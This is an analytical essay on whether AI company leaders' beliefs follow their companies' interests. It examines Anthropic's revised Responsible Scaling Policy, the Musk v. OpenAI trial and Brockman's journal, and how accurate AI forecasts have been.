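A belief that changes when interests change, while the evidence stays the same, is a warning sign of motivated reasoning. The timing of version 3.0 is suspicious because it appeared as the promise was becoming expensive to keep. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of the two thresholds for AI research. But it said that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Its leaders also saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the thresholds with more expensive requirements within two years.

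However, the threshold that Opus 4.6 was approaching required a written explanation, not a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who often criticizes AI companies, agreed that Anthropic was right to release the model with its existing safeguards. But in *Claude Opus 4.6* he also thought that the company's process for judging such models was breaking down and wasn't on track to reliably get the right answer for the next major one.

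Karnofsky had also been pushing for the change since February 2025, a year before the company made it. He says the process was long and difficult and he wishes it had been faster. This is good evidence that he didn't make up his reasons when Opus 4.6 arrived, but it is weaker evidence about his colleagues. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP and the board approves them. People who had resisted a sound argument for a year may have accepted it once it became convenient.

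The people involved also had money at stake. A LessWrong commenter noted that Amodei would become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and that Karnofsky would too, through marriage. But Amodei already had a stake in the company when it made the promise in 2023, so having a stake can't by itself explain the change of mind. The growth of that stake might explain it, since stopping would cost Anthropic far more in 2026 than in 2023, when it was smaller.

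Another commenter suggested a less selfish motive. Because the founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, a successful sale of shares could pay for much more AI safety research, perhaps ten times the yearly spending at the time. The commenter admitted that anyone who held the shares and reasoned this way should worry about bias. People in experiments often approved of their own moral biases, so a founder might also approve of this motive and be less likely to correct for it.

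It also matters whether the evidence changed. One of Anthropic's harshest critics on LessWrong says they told its staff for years that no AI company could protect its models against state-backed hackers without halting its work, and that nearly all the staff they told dismissed this. If the critic was right, the company's later conclusion about security is sound, because someone with no wish to defend Anthropic reached it first. But that would also mean much of the evidence was already available in 2023.

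The wishful thinking may therefore have come earlier, when the company made the promise. In 2023, believing that it could meet such standards had few drawbacks for Anthropic and helped it attract employees who cared about safety. Karnofsky concedes that he already doubted that anyone could make models safe from state hackers if powerful AI arrived soon, but he supported the goal anyway, partly because he hoped people would eventually "figure something out". An easy promise about a distant problem is at least as good a place to look for motivated reasoning as the later decision to drop that promise, where critics usually look.

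Defenders of the revision can point out that the argument about rivals predates it. When METR introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, it said a developer could carry on if its rivals were too dangerous and it had tried everything else, but would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Kaplan also warned senators that year about the downsides of too much caution.

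But the first RSP was much stricter than this. One critic quoted a passage in which Anthropic wrote that danger from other companies' models would not justify danger from its own, which is nearly the opposite of its position in 2026.

Some staff had also described the policy as binding. The critic who had warned about security said employees had told them this more than a dozen times, and quoted an exchange with the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger replied that he had been answering the complaint that the RSP didn't make clear when the company would pause. He said that it did, and that whether Anthropic might later change the policy was a separate question. The critic compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them.

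The critic is more persuasive here, since few people who hear a company make a commitment assume it means "until we decide otherwise". Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself, and says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. Even if many employees believed the promise was firm, that doesn't show why their leaders changed it.

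It is harder to judge whether Anthropic held welcome and unwelcome evidence to the same standard. In 2025 it added safeguards in response to ambiguous evidence about biological weapons, but in 2026 it gave ambiguous evidence as one reason for loosening its policy. The difference in burden could justify this, as in the calculation above. More troubling, the company wanted strong evidence of danger before asking other people to act, but had little evidence for its claim that pausing alone would do harm. It acknowledges in version 3.0 that the situation it fears hasn't happened yet. But nobody could have tested the claim about pausing, and critics who say a pause would set a useful example have no better evidence.

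There is little sign that the company was saying things it didn't believe. It could have kept the promise and defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, which it says would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It could also have waited and used its exception for rivals. Instead it announced an unpopular change and explained why. Karnofsky gave an unflattering account of the pressure inside the company, and even the critic who accused other staff of misleading people said that he had been clear and consistent. This evidence makes strategic speech less likely, but it doesn't count against motivated reasoning.

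Anthropic has accepted some unwelcome conclusions on closely related questions. Activating ASL-3 meant extra work and annoyed some customers, because the filters sometimes blocked harmless requests. The delay in November is more relevant, because it shows that the company's leaders can decide to slow down alone when they think the risk is high enough. But the company could bear the consequences of both steps, and nobody has yet seen it accept a conclusion that threatened its survival as a leading developer.

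### Whether firm promises prevent rationalization

People who expect to be tempted can decide in advance what they will do. In 2023 Anthropic could think about a pause calmly, because it had no dangerous model to release and much less money at stake. A firm promise would have bound its leaders to that judgment later, when they had stronger incentives to reach a different one. Karnofsky agrees that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but he objects that firm ones can force a company to do the wrong thing, because nobody can foresee how AI will develop.

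He says that under the old policy, the company put a lot of effort into stopping thieves from copying its models, and he worries that it neglected duller security work that would have protected it against more types of attack. Employees who think a rule is unreasonable may also satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. He thinks the best goals are difficult but possible, much as a runner goes faster by trying to beat a personal record than the world record.

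Which side is right depends partly on how often the promise would turn out to be correct. Let q be the chance that, when the trigger comes, pausing really is the right decision. A company that always keeps its promise will be right with probability q. Now imagine leaders who decide at the time and are biased against pausing. When a pause is right they choose it only half the time, and when it is wrong they avoid it 95% of the time. Their chance of being right is:

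0.5q + 0.95(1 − q)

If q is 80%, the promise is right 80% of the time and the leaders only 59%. If q is 40%, the promise is right 40% of the time and the leaders 77%. The promise does better only if q is above about 66%, so even badly biased leaders can be right more often than a badly written rule.

But the two mistakes may not be equally harmful. If wrongly carrying on is ten times as bad as wrongly pausing, the promise is the better choice whenever q is above about 16%. This probably explains much of the disagreement. A critic who thinks a single wrong release could kill everyone will prefer the promise even if it would usually be a mistake. Karnofsky aims to reduce risk where he can, and he thinks a company that stopped for no good reason would lose influence it could have used to make AI safer.

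The calculation leaves out how a promise can affect rivals. One commenter compared the RSP to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating may do no good once an enemy has attacked, but a country that would certainly retaliate is less likely to be attacked. The commenter argued that the promise to pause was likewise meant to prevent a race, so the fact that keeping it would be a bad idea during a race is no reason to drop it.

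The comparison is only partly convincing, because retaliation hurts the attacker, while a pause helps any rival who wants to get ahead. A firm promise could reassure a company that is racing because it is afraid of Anthropic, but it would encourage one that is racing to win. Karnofsky says that at least some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. If he is right, the promise would not have deterred those companies even if they had believed it. The commenter's best point is that Anthropic's promise was never firm enough to test whether deterrence would work.

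The old policy was a weak guard against rationalization because the people it was supposed to restrain could change it, and the main thing stopping them was that changing it was slow and embarrassing. GovAI suggests some firmer promises that would be less burdensome than a pause, such as keeping a minimum number of safety staff or requiring board approval to release any model above a certain level of ability. A company could also let an outside body decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but still decide for itself what to do next. That would protect the judgment of risk from the pressure Karnofsky describes without forcing the company to follow a bad rule.

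Karnofsky gives reasons for moving slowly on outside review. A careless reviewer could do a lot of damage, since the company couldn't defend itself in public without revealing secrets. Suitable reviewers are also scarce, because many people who understand the subject have friends at Anthropic or hope for donations from its employees. These are real difficulties, but the company's own executives have a much larger stake in the outcome than any reviewer would.

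### What outsiders can't tell

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have dropped the promise if its models had still been far from the expensive thresholds. Karnofsky's early support for the change suggests it might have. The best evidence would be what board members and executives said about his proposal during 2025, and whether their objections faded as the thresholds came closer, but none of that is public.

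Outsiders also can't tell whether the old policy had already biased the company's findings. Karnofsky thinks it hadn't, but he was one of the people under pressure, and people are poor judges of how much their wishes have affected their judgment. To check, someone would need the internal test results and the arguments staff made about them before learning what the company would decide.

Karnofsky also says he has a private document describing when a pause by one company would be a good idea. If he published it before such a situation arose, outsiders could later compare what Anthropic did with what he had said it should do. The comparison wouldn't show whether a pause would have made the world safer, because that depends on how rivals and governments would have responded.

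## Whether AI leaders' beliefs follow their companies' interests

Anthropic's record alone can't show whether AI leaders in general believe what suits them. If they do, most should hold beliefs that favor their companies, and those beliefs should change when the companies' interests change. The table compares public statements by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Anthropic's Amodei.

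| Leader and subject | Earlier view | Later view | What suited the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman on regulation | May 2023: the government should license powerful models | May 2025: having to get approval before a release would be "disastrous" | By 2025, waiting for approval could have let rivals catch up |
| Altman on computing capacity | February 2023: it is safer to build powerful AI soon, while there is less spare computing power | From early 2024: the world needs far more chips and data centers | OpenAI needed more computing power to train and sell its models |
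| Zuckerberg on open models | July 2024: releasing models for anyone to download is good for Meta and safer for the world | July 2025: Meta must be careful about which models it releases this way | Meta did not sell access to its models in 2024, but by 2025 it was spending heavily to build leading ones |
| Huang on chip export controls | May 2023: controls could badly damage American technology companies | May 2025: controls have failed | Controls cost Nvidia sales in China |
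| Amodei on chip export controls | January 2025: strict controls are essential | January 2026: selling advanced chips to China is still a serious mistake | Controls hold back Chinese rivals, and Anthropic doesn't sell chips |

Every row fits the idea that interests shape beliefs, but people tend to remember and repeat the examples that look self-serving. Suppose a leader has 20 opinions on policy, and ten of them suit the company by chance. A critic who collects only those ten may conclude that the leader believes whatever benefits the company. Asking when each belief appeared and whether it changed is more informative.

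Altman's support for regulation is older than OpenAI. In a private email to Elon Musk in May 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he proposed an AI project and wrote that they would "aggressively support all regulation". He also wrote that nobody could stop the development of AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. That belief later became very convenient for him, but he held it before he had an AI company to protect. He was trying to win Musk over, though, so the email may not fully reflect what he thought.

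Altman's view of licensing did change after OpenAI became a large business. But a critic could call both positions self-serving, since a license might have kept newcomers out in 2023 and slowed OpenAI down in 2025. Altman could also point to the January 2025 release of a model close to the best American ones by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which made delay look riskier. It would help to know how many academics who favored licensing in 2023 and had no stake in an AI company changed their minds for the same reason.

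His views on computing capacity are harder to reconcile. He argued in his February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, that building powerful AI sooner could make progress more gradual. If developers waited while the world built up a large stock of chips, someone could run the first powerful system on all of them at once, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to adapt. A year later he said the world needed far more chips and data centers than anyone planned to build. Building them seems likely to create the stock he had warned about.

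Altman's defenders can reply that only idle chips cause a sudden jump, and that companies use new ones immediately. This answers the objection but doesn't give a safety reason for building more chips. OpenAI still planned to move quickly after one of its reasons for doing so no longer applied, as we would expect if Altman had chosen the plan first and looked for reasons afterward. But people often have several reasons for a plan and can honestly keep it when one no longer holds.

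Zuckerberg was open about Meta's interest. In his 2024 letter in favor of open models, he said that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving them away cost it little. In April 2024, he also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing models openly if a change in their abilities made that irresponsible. His 2025 letter was more cautious, which looks convenient, but he had stated the exception before he needed it. That counts in his favor, although the exception was vague enough for Meta to decide when it applied.

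Huang and Amodei know many of the same facts about export controls but have reached opposite conclusions, and each man's conclusion suits his company. Huang argues that controls push Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Amodei argues that a shortage of chips is the main thing holding back Chinese AI developers. Both could be right, since controls might slow Chinese AI for several years and still help Chinese chipmakers in the long run. They would then disagree mainly about which effect matters more, and the evidence on that is unclear enough for wishful thinking to influence either man's answer.

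In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which gave Amodei a reason to keep quiet about chip sales. Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he still compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. This is a small piece of evidence that his views don't simply follow his company's interests. Huang's views can't be tested in the same way, because Nvidia's interest in selling to China has stayed much the same.

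### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Public statements can't show whether leaders believe what they say. OpenAI is unusual because a lawsuit revealed much of what its founders wrote in private. They started it as a nonprofit in 2015, and Musk, one of the founders, gave it $38 million in its first years. In 2024 he sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for turning it into a business. The suit went to trial in April 2026, and Musk's lawyers used Brockman's private journal as evidence.

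By 2017 the founders had come to believe that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks. Emails published by OpenAI (2024) suggest that this belief began with evidence, although it was also convenient for anyone who might own shares in a company that replaced the nonprofit. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, reported that researchers had learned to spread one large experiment across hundreds of chips. As a result, he wrote, a laboratory needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power as before to compete. On July 21 Brockman proposed adding a for-profit company from 2018. Detailed negotiations over shares followed in August and September.

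OpenAI chose which emails to publish, though, and someone can hope to get rich long before they write it down.

Musk also thought that OpenAI needed more than donations. In November 2015 he had already suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports that he insisted it raise "billions" of dollars to be relevant compared with Google. In September 2017 he had his wealth manager register a for-profit company as OpenAI's proposed new form. He wanted a majority of its shares, initial control and the job of chief executive. Brockman testified that Musk wanted full control partly to help him raise $80 billion to colonize Mars, according to Reuters' *Musk Wanted $80 Billion to Colonize Mars Testifies OpenAI President* (2026).

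The talks failed, Musk left in February 2018, and he started a rival company, xAI, in 2023. At the trial he told jurors that "it's not OK to steal a charity". He seems to have objected to a for-profit much more strongly once he had no prospect of controlling it. However, according to notes of a September 2017 call, he said the new company should be an "essentially philanthropic endeavor", and a founder can reasonably support one version of a plan and object to another.

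The clearest sign of motivated reasoning is in an email that Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman on September 20, 2017, on behalf of himself and Brockman. They wrote that they had let "the idea of financial return" in two or three years' time drive their decisions. Because they thought their own shares were good enough, they wrote, they had not asked hard questions about who would control AGI. This resembles Kunda's suggestion that a wish may affect only which questions people ask. Sutskever and Brockman say they had hardly considered whether it was safe for Musk to have control, so they don't seem to have persuaded themselves that it was.

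They noticed the problem within weeks and told the people they were negotiating with, which is evidence that people can sometimes catch themselves. But they were about to refuse Musk's terms, and admitting their faults may have been meant to soften the refusal. In the same email they told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgment, partly because his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed.

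### Brockman's journal

Brockman's journal also mentions money. In a 2017 entry quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk*, he wrote that this was their only chance "to get out from Elon", then asked himself what would "take me to $1B". *What Will Take Me To $1B?* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he wrote this days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, though accounts of the date differ. According to *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), he testified that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation, but that "it definitely mattered". At the trial he valued his OpenAI stake at about $30 billion.

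Money was one of his motives, by his own account, but that doesn't show how far it affected his beliefs. Someone who wants a billion dollars might still be right that building AGI will take billions of dollars.

The most often quoted entry dates from November 6, 2017, when Brockman, Sutskever and Altman were deciding what to do about Musk. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public mission. He also wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they created a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as evidence of a secret plan.

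OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives longer extracts and a different explanation. In October, Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time, and agreeing not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. OpenAI says they never accepted, because they thought accepting and then creating a for-profit without him would be deceptive. It also says Musk and his staff knew the two men preferred a for-profit.

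This is a plausible reading of the line about a lie, since Brockman was explaining why he should not say something, but it fits other lines less well. He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that if they did create a for-profit, Musk would "correctly" say that they hadn't been honest about still wanting one. He called taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him "pretty morally bankrupt". But Brockman may not have gone on to do what he was worried about. According to the same entry, Sutskever felt that they morally shouldn't remove Musk and should try to make the nonprofit work.

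They tried to raise money for the nonprofit over the next few months. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that to keep it they should try their best to remain a nonprofit. Compared with the journal entry from November, this looks like strategic speech. But he also said in the same email that there was a much larger appetite for investments than for donations, and that Altman was working on another way to raise funds. Musk could have inferred that a for-profit was still possible. "Try our best" was also compatible with preferring a for-profit and expecting to need one.

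In March 2019, a year after Musk resigned, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI says it sent Musk the announcement in advance, and that he asked only for a clear statement that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

These records suggest that the founders sincerely believed they needed far more money than donations could provide. They also suggest that Brockman wanted to be rich and thought about how much to tell Musk, so one person can evidently combine a sincere belief with a financial motive and strategic speech in the same month. It is harder to tell whether the founders looked seriously enough at other ways to raise the money. In the November entry, Brockman estimated that they needed at most $150 million for 2018 and wrote that more money wouldn't make them move faster at that point. The need for billions was therefore a forecast, which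 left more room for wishful thinking than an immediate expense would have.

The trial did not settle which side was right. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent Musk's fraud claims to trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), she cited a September 2017 email in which Shivon Zilis, a go-between, told Musk that Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit structure. She cited it alongside the journal entry written two months later. After a three-week trial, the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

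The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. It is a mistake to cite the verdict as evidence that the founders kept their promises, or the journal as evidence that a court found them dishonest.

### A donation that staff opposed

In his email of January 2018, Brockman also wrote that OpenAI should give governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice", because officials seemed to mistrust recommendations from companies. He later gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman then told staff he had no plans to give the fund another $25 million, and called the matter "so much of a distraction".

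Brockman's beliefs may not have changed in either direction. He may have thought all along that heavy regulation would do harm, and found after 2018 that he could afford to oppose it. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, reported from internal messages that pressure from OpenAI's own employees made him drop the second gift, so dropping it doesn't show that he changed his mind about the fund.

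The employees' reaction matters more for theories of motivated reasoning. In Bénabou's model, staff tend to adopt their leaders' denial. Many of OpenAI's staff would presumably profit from lighter regulation, but enough of them objected that the company's president changed what he did with his own money.

### Conclusions that cost money

Commercial interest alone does not easily explain Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, on February 27, 2026, the government banned Anthropic from government contracts and designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that officials consider a threat to national security. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reports that rivals then accepted the "all lawful use" terms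 that Anthropic had rejected.

Amodei said current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. People who sell AI models don't usually want to believe the models are unreliable, so this conclusion ran fairly directly against his company's interest.

The refusal may still have served Anthropic's interests, by helping it attract customers and employees who care about responsible AI. But Anthropic had also dropped its pause commitment that February. If a desire for money explains that decision and a desire for good publicity explains the refusal, it is hard to think of a decision that self-interest couldn't explain. The other AI companies also wanted staff and customers, and they accepted the terms. Different values are the simplest explanation, although Anthropic may also have had more to lose than its rivals from looking unprincipled.

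The refusal is better evidence about values than about beliefs in general. Someone can give up a contract on principle and still be too hopeful about whether their company makes the world safer. Giving up the contract might even strengthen that hope, because it gives the company's leaders another reason to see themselves as the responsible ones.

More recently, employees have expressed doubts that could cost them a great deal. On November 24, 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop.

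If people in these companies believed whatever raised the value of their shares, few of them would say this. Their doubts are much better evidence against that idea than a chief executive's public statement, because an employee gains little by making colleagues nervous about the product. But "many" could mean a small minority of the employees at two large companies, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist. A rumor that a company has a model too powerful to release may also impress investors. These employees may still share other convenient beliefs with their leaders, such as the belief that if somebody is going to build such models, it should be their own company.

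How much should an outsider learn when people speak against their interests? Take the listener who gave a 40% chance to the claim that a pause by one company would make the world less safe, and moved only to 50% when a company leader endorsed it. Now suppose instead that someone who campaigns for pauses concedes the claim. Such a person might do this 20% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. The listener should then move from 40% to about 73%:

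(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 0.73

The same reasoning applies when AI employees say that their own models are dangerous. It holds only if the speaker gives something up by speaking, so an outsider has to check the speaker's interests before counting a statement as one made against them.

### Whether the convenient beliefs were wrong

AI companies benefit when investors believe that AI will improve quickly, so outsiders had good reason to distrust their leaders' forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts about AI against 18 months of results. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. AI experts expected too little progress, and the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) were furthest off.

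Todd's own forecast was also too low. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September the best models had reached 94%.

Anyone who ignored the forecasts because of the leaders' motives would therefore have ended up further from the truth. But the leaders may still have been biased. Suppose some measure of progress will reach 100. An outsider who has seen only released models predicts 60. A company leader who has seen unreleased models would predict 90 if unbiased, but wants to impress investors and so comes to believe it will reach 110. The leader misses by 10 and the outsider by 40, although only the leader is biased.

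Now suppose both are asked how likely a new model is to be safe, and nobody has especially good evidence. Without wishful thinking, both would say 50%. If a similar wish raises the leader's answer to 70%, the leader has no extra knowledge to make up for the bias. Inside information about what models can do outweighed a fair amount of wishful thinking in the earlier case, but leaders may have no such advantage on questions of safety or strategy.

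Eighteen months is also a short test, and AI happened to advance very fast during it. People who always predict fast progress will look skilled in such a period. To tell skill from constant optimism, we would also need to score the same leaders' predictions in a period of slow progress, when constant optimists would do badly.

In a July 2017 email, OpenAI's Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that within three years he expected robotics to be completely solved, AI to prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and chatbots to be convincing. Almost none of this had happened by 2020, though most of it has happened since. He also thought that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, far less than the largest companies now spend on data centers in a year. He was right about the direction of AI and the importance of computing power, but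 too optimistic about dates and costs.

The founders' forecasts about safety did much worse. In the same email, Sutskever wrote that by the end of August OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as slightly altered images, that trick a model into making mistakes. Researchers were still working on them years later. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. Nearly nine years later, OpenAI employees told Axios they doubted the company's strongest models could be released safely.

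These are a few forecasts from two people, both writing to the organization's main donor, whom they needed to impress. They may not have fully believed their forecasts, or they may have persuaded themselves while writing, as the debaters did while preparing. People also underestimate how long their own projects will take even when nobody is paying them. Still, we would expect this contrast if leaders know a lot about what AI can do and much less about how to control it.

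Pessimism can be convenient too. In December 2018 Musk told OpenAI's leaders that without dramatic changes, their chance of being relevant next to Google's AI laboratories was "0%. Not 1%." He had left OpenAI that February, saying he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, his car company, so it suited him to think OpenAI would fail. However, OpenAI did change dramatically over the next few years, so his forecast may have been less wrong than it now sounds.

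### When the accusation turns on the critics

Critics of AI companies have their own reasons to prefer certain conclusions. A safety organization may find it easier to raise money if donors think AI is very dangerous. A researcher who has predicted disaster for ten years would find it painful to be wrong, even if it meant everyone was safe. People who have long dismissed AI as hype also have a reputation at stake, and after the past 18 months they need excuses more than company leaders do. Identity may influence many of these critics more than money does.

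Musk is an extreme example, since he accused OpenAI of greed while running a company that competes with it. OpenAI calls his lawsuits a strategy of harassment meant to slow it down and help xAI. That may be why he sued, but his motive has no bearing on whether OpenAI's founders had promised to keep it a nonprofit, which depends on what they said to him and to each other. Each side had a good argument about the other's motives, but the main question was still open after three weeks of testimony.

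Some of the witnesses had stakes as well. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), two former members of OpenAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about concerns over Altman's truthfulness. They had helped to fire him in 2023 and lost their seats when he returned, so they had reason to want the public to think they had been right. But they had also seen Altman's conduct up close, which most people without a stake had not. A court that excluded everyone with a motive would lose nearly everyone who knew what happened, and a debate about AI that did the same would lose nearly everyone with direct knowledge.

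People who argue from motive should at least apply the same standard to both sides. A critic who doubts Altman's change of mind on licensing could imagine a safety group dropping an expensive demand just as its main donor lost interest, and ask whether they would call that a sincere response to new evidence. A similar exercise reduced bias in the experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston.

It would also help if critics identified the company's interest before looking at the leader's belief. For export controls, anyone could have predicted that Nvidia would gain from selling chips to China and that Anthropic would gain if Chinese developers had fewer of them. It is much harder to predict whether caution helps or hurts Anthropic. An accusation of bias is therefore stronger against Huang on export controls than against Amodei when he calls for a slowdown, even though Huang's argument may be correct.

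When both sides are biased, the truth may be close to one side's estimate or outside the range between them. Suppose company leaders put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and their critics put it at 50%. The right figure could be above 50% if both groups have overlooked the same danger, or below 5% if both have made the same mistake about how AI systems behave. Someone who assumes both are exaggerating and settles on about 27% could therefore be far off. In the forecasts Todd scored, the answer was close to one end of the range, and a reader who had split the difference between the company leaders and the superforecasters would have expected too little.
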